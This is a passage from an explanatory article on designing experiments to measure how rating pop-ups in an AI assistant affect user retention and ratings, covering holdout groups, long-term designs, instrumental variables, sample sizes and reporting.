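Suppose each group has 1,000 new users, 400 of whom leave before their third session. Of the 600 who reach it, 360 are still active a month later. If the request has no effect, 60% of the users who saw it will still be active, compared with 36% of the whole control group. An analyst who compared those figures would wrongly conclude that the request raised retention by 24 percentage points.

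The company can avoid this by using the same rule in both groups to decide when a request is due. When a control user reaches the third session, the system records that it would have shown a request but doesn't show it. The analyst compares users from that moment on, as in the freemium trial. This excludes users who leave before the third session from both groups.

The method gives a fair comparison only for the first request. If that request makes some people leave, fewer users in the asked group will reach the point where a second request would appear, and those who do will differ from the control users who reach it. To study repeated requests, the company should measure from the first such point and include everyone who reached it, even those who later left.

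The version must also not affect the event itself, which rules out a policy like Kapa's that depends on how many questions people ask. For surveys about particular actions, LinkedIn draws its sample from members who perform the action for the first time that month, so heavy users don't get extra chances to be selected. Duan and colleagues note the drawback that active members tend to qualify early and most of the surveys go out in the first days of the month. A company could instead survey users at the start of their first session each week. It would then ask everyone under the same conditions, but longer after the event it wanted to know about.

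### A group that never receives a request

A two-week experiment can't measure how years of occasional rating requests affect users. To measure that, a company needs a group of users it never asks for ratings. It should assign users to this group when they sign up and keep them there through every later change to the product.

Collis's *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes a similar holdout group at Facebook, which sees none of the interventions that the company tests on other users. Comparing this group with everyone else gives the combined effect of many changes over a long period. Members of a never-asked group should instead get the same models, features and thumbs buttons as other users, and miss only the requests for ratings. Otherwise the comparison would mix the effect of asking with the effect of every other update.

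LinkedIn's rotating survey groups can't replace a group that is never asked, because members outside the current group may have seen the survey in earlier weeks. Comparing the current group with these members measures the effect of one more request. A comparison with a never-asked group would also include the effect of any earlier requests.

A group that is never asked for ratings is easy to contaminate. Another team at the company may email the group a survey, or someone in the group may use a second account that receives requests. A programmer in the group may hear a colleague complain about the pop-up. A company that sells to teams could assign whole teams to the group, but it would then need more users, because people on the same team tend to behave alike.

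### Stopping the requests

If a company measures return rates while it is still asking users for ratings, the results reflect both the immediate interruption and any lasting change in how people feel. To separate the two, the company can stop asking and see whether the groups' return rates still differ.

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how Google did this with search advertisements. They wanted to know whether showing people more or worse ads made them less inclined to click on ads later. Their design has three periods, which would work as follows for rating requests:

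1. For a few weeks, neither group sees a request. A difference at this stage would point to a fault in the assignment or the records.
2. For about three months, one group sees requests and the other doesn't.
3. For another few weeks, neither group sees any. A difference that remains must come from the earlier requests, apart from chance.

Hohnhold and colleagues had tried to find the lasting effect by modeling the results from the middle period. They found this basically impossible, because small shifts in the immediate effect, such as seasonal ones, could be larger than the lasting effect. Treating both groups identically at the end removed the immediate effect without a model.

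The last period could also measure how past requests change ratings if the company showed both groups one identical request instead of none. The two groups would then answer the same question on the same day, after different histories of requests. The comparison would still need care if past requests had driven some dissatisfied users away, because those users would be missing from only one group.

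To avoid waiting months for a result, Google added a second comparison during the middle period. Each day, it showed the experimental ads to a new random sample from a large pool of users who otherwise saw the usual ads. These users saw the same ads as the long-term group but had not had time to adapt to them. A company could likewise request ratings each day from a few users in a pool that had never been asked, and compare their ratings with those of regularly asked users who saw the same question. It should draw each person only once, since even one request might have a lasting effect.

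Google found that people's willingness to click moved toward a new level along a roughly exponential curve. If irritation with pop-ups built up the same way and reached half its final level in four weeks, a two-week test would detect only 29% of the eventual effect (1 − 0.5^0.5), and a 12-week test would detect 87.5%. The four-week figure is hypothetical, and a company would have to measure its own.

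The ad studies led Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. This benefited both users and the business, although short tests might have favored showing more ads. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) say in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the method also applies outside advertising. Rating requests are a reasonable parallel, since more requests produce more ratings this week and any loss of goodwill may come later. But nobody has published a study of this kind on rating requests in an AI assistant.

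### Why a random request cannot isolate the effect of answering

Showing a rating request to randomly chosen users gives an unconfounded estimate of the effect of seeing it. A company can't assign people to answer, but it could try to estimate the effect of answering by using the random request as an instrumental variable. Bach and Eckman did this with a survey panel, using the random choice of whom to invite to estimate the effect of joining.

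The instrument would be *A*, the random request, and the company would attribute any resulting difference to *R*, answering. If a share *p* of users answer when asked, the estimate is:

estimated effect of answering = average exposure effect / *p*

If asking affects only the users who answer, dividing its average effect on everyone asked by the share who answer gives the average effect on those who answered. For example, if 20% of users answer and asking makes users one percentage point more likely to return on average, the average gain among those who answered must be five percentage points.

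This technique requires the request to affect behavior only through answering, a condition called the exclusion restriction. A pop-up violates the condition if it changes the people who close it. If *a* is the average effect on people who would answer and *b* the average effect on the rest, dividing the exposure effect by *p* actually gives:

*a* + *b* × (1 − *p*) / *p*

With a 2% response rate, the multiplier on *b* is 49. If the request had no effect on users who answer and made everyone else 0.1 percentage points less likely to return, the company would conclude that answering lowers the return rate by 4.9 points. In the freemium trial, where 18.4% of users answered, the technique would turn the 0.46-point effect into an estimated 2.5-point effect of answering, even if the pop-up had raised every user's chance of paying by 0.46 points.

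Treurniet used an instrument more defensibly. A place on the first list of farmers to interview raised the chance of an interview by 73 percentage points, so any effect of being listed on farmers who weren't interviewed would distort the estimate much less. Selection might still have brought more farmers to the first training on the product, because the researchers phoned selected farmers and often held the interviews and the training on the same day in the same place. Treurniet reasoned that this should matter most for farmers invited several days ahead. He found no larger effect among them, which is reassuring but doesn't rule the problem out.

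A company would have similar difficulty measuring the effect on people who noticed the request. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks (2026)* points out that random assignment gives the effect of being assigned to a treatment, whether or not people pay attention to it. Researchers often add questions to check who paid attention, but the treatment can affect the accuracy of those checks. If the treatment is a pop-up, the check would also be another request to the user.

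To study the effect of answering a question, a company could randomize users after they agree to take part. A small card would ask whether the user has time for a question. Half of those who click "yes" would see the question, and the rest would see a thank-you note saying that the company has enough answers for now. Both groups would have accepted the same invitation, so a later difference between them would come from the question or the note. The results would apply only to willing users, and some people might be annoyed to volunteer and then be turned away.

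### How many users the experiments need

Small effects need large experiments. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference between two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, a company needs approximately:

users per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For an increase of 0.46 percentage points from a base of 12%, the formula gives about 80,000 users in each group. The freemium trial had a little over half that many in each group, so even if the true effect equals the one it measured, a repeat of the same size would reach significance only about half the time.

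An interaction is harder to detect than the effect in an ordinary test, which compares two averages, each from half of the users. The interaction combines four averages, each from a quarter of the users. Each average has twice the variance because it comes from half as many people, and there are twice as many averages, so the result has four times the variance. The company therefore needs four times as many users to estimate the interaction as precisely.

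| What the company wants to detect, from a base of 12% | Users per group | Total users |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of asking of 0.46 points | 80,000 | 160,000 |
| Interaction of 0.46 points | 160,000 | 640,000 |
| Interaction of 0.23 points | 640,000 | 2.5 million |

Interactions are often smaller than the effects they modify, so the last row may be the most realistic. Even a large company may learn only that the interaction is too small to reverse its decision about the new version, but that could be all it needs to know.

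The never-asked group can be a small share of users if the product has many users. With 5% of users in the group, detecting a 0.46-point effect would take about 42,000 never-asked users and 800,000 others. All the totals count only users who reach the point where the product would ask for a rating. If the company also includes users who never reach it, and they make up half of all users, the effect shrinks by half and the experiment needs roughly twice as many users as one restricted to those who reach it.

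### What a small product can do

An experiment on a product with 5,000 users is too small to measure an effect of half a percentage point. With 2,500 people in each group and a base rate of 12%, it has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 2.6 points. It could reveal that a pop-up was doing serious damage, but would probably miss smaller effects.

Researchers who run health trials face the same trade-off. The MERIT project ("measurement reactions in trials") brought experts together in Britain in 2018 to decide what to do about it. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* (French, Miles and colleagues, 2021) presents the resulting 14 recommendations. French and colleagues say that the bias is often small enough to ignore, and that a Solomon design is worthwhile only when several warning signs suggest a serious problem. The signs include repeated measurement, a short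 follow-up, self-reported outcomes, and measurement that differs between groups. The recommendations rest partly on expert judgment, since the evidence behind them includes the review in which Miles and colleagues found only a very small average effect.

French and colleagues also advise researchers to compare the measurement with the treatment. This comparison is useful for AI products because a new version may differ from the old one only in slightly better wording. If users barely notice the change but have to close a survey pop-up, the survey could affect them more than the new version does.

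The safest option for a small product is to show rating requests to a random 10% of users in each version and compare return rates only among the other 90%. Those users saw no requests, so asking can't bias the comparison and its effect doesn't need to be estimated. The test needs only 11% more users than one that compared all users.

The disadvantage is that there would be too few ratings to compare the versions. If 10,000 people used each version, 10% were asked for a rating, and 2% of those replied, each version would get 20 ratings. An 80% satisfaction rate would then have a margin of error of about 17 points. Asking everyone would produce 200 ratings and a margin of about 5.5 points, still too wide to detect most improvements. A small company would do better to use the written comments to find faults, and to have reviewers grade a sample of answers without knowing which version produced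 them.

If the company does want to measure the effect of asking, it can make the experiment more sensitive:

- It can use a stronger contrast, such as three requests against none. If the effect were three times as large, the experiment would need only a ninth as many users. But the result would apply to frequent asking, and the effect may not grow in proportion.
- It can adjust for how much people used the product before the experiment. If past and later use have a correlation of 0.7, this removes about half of the variance (0.7² = 0.49) and halves the number of users required.
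- It can repeat a small experiment with each new version and pool the results. French and colleagues recommend the same for small studies inside health trials, which are imprecise individually but can contribute to a meta-analysis.

Having each user spend one month with requests and another without them would also reduce the noise, because users would serve as their own controls. But a request in the first month might still affect the second. In the freemium trial, the gap in subscriptions remained after 90 days, so a break of a week or two between the months might not be enough.

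### What to log and report

Many of these designs are impossible to reconstruct afterward unless the company kept the right records. Besides logging every request with its trigger and probability, the company should record:

- each user's version and asking group, with the date of assignment
- every moment when the policy called for a request but the system withheld it
- whether the request actually appeared on the screen, for how long, and whether the user answered, closed or ignored it
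- requests from other teams, including emailed surveys
- any change to the wording, position or stated purpose of the request

The company should choose its main outcome, its follow-up period and its rules for excluding users before it sees the results. French and colleagues recommend including any analysis of measurement effects in the study plan. This matters because the freemium result was significant only when the analysis left out people who had paid before the request.

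A report on the test should state, for each version, how many users were assigned to it, reached the moment for a request, saw one and answered it. Readers can then check whether the versions differed in how often they triggered requests or how often users answered them. The report should also give separate return rates for users who did and did not see requests, and a confidence interval for the effect of asking. "No significant effect" could mean an interval from −0.1 to 0.1 points or one from −3 to 3, and only the narrower one would justify ignoring the requests.

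The wording of the result should match what the experiment measured. "Satisfaction rose from 75% to 78%" sounds like a claim about all users. If the company asked 10% of users for a rating and 2% of those replied, it could instead write that 78% of the people who answered a request in the new version were satisfied, compared with 75% in the old one. It could add that it doesn't know how users who saw no request would have rated either version.
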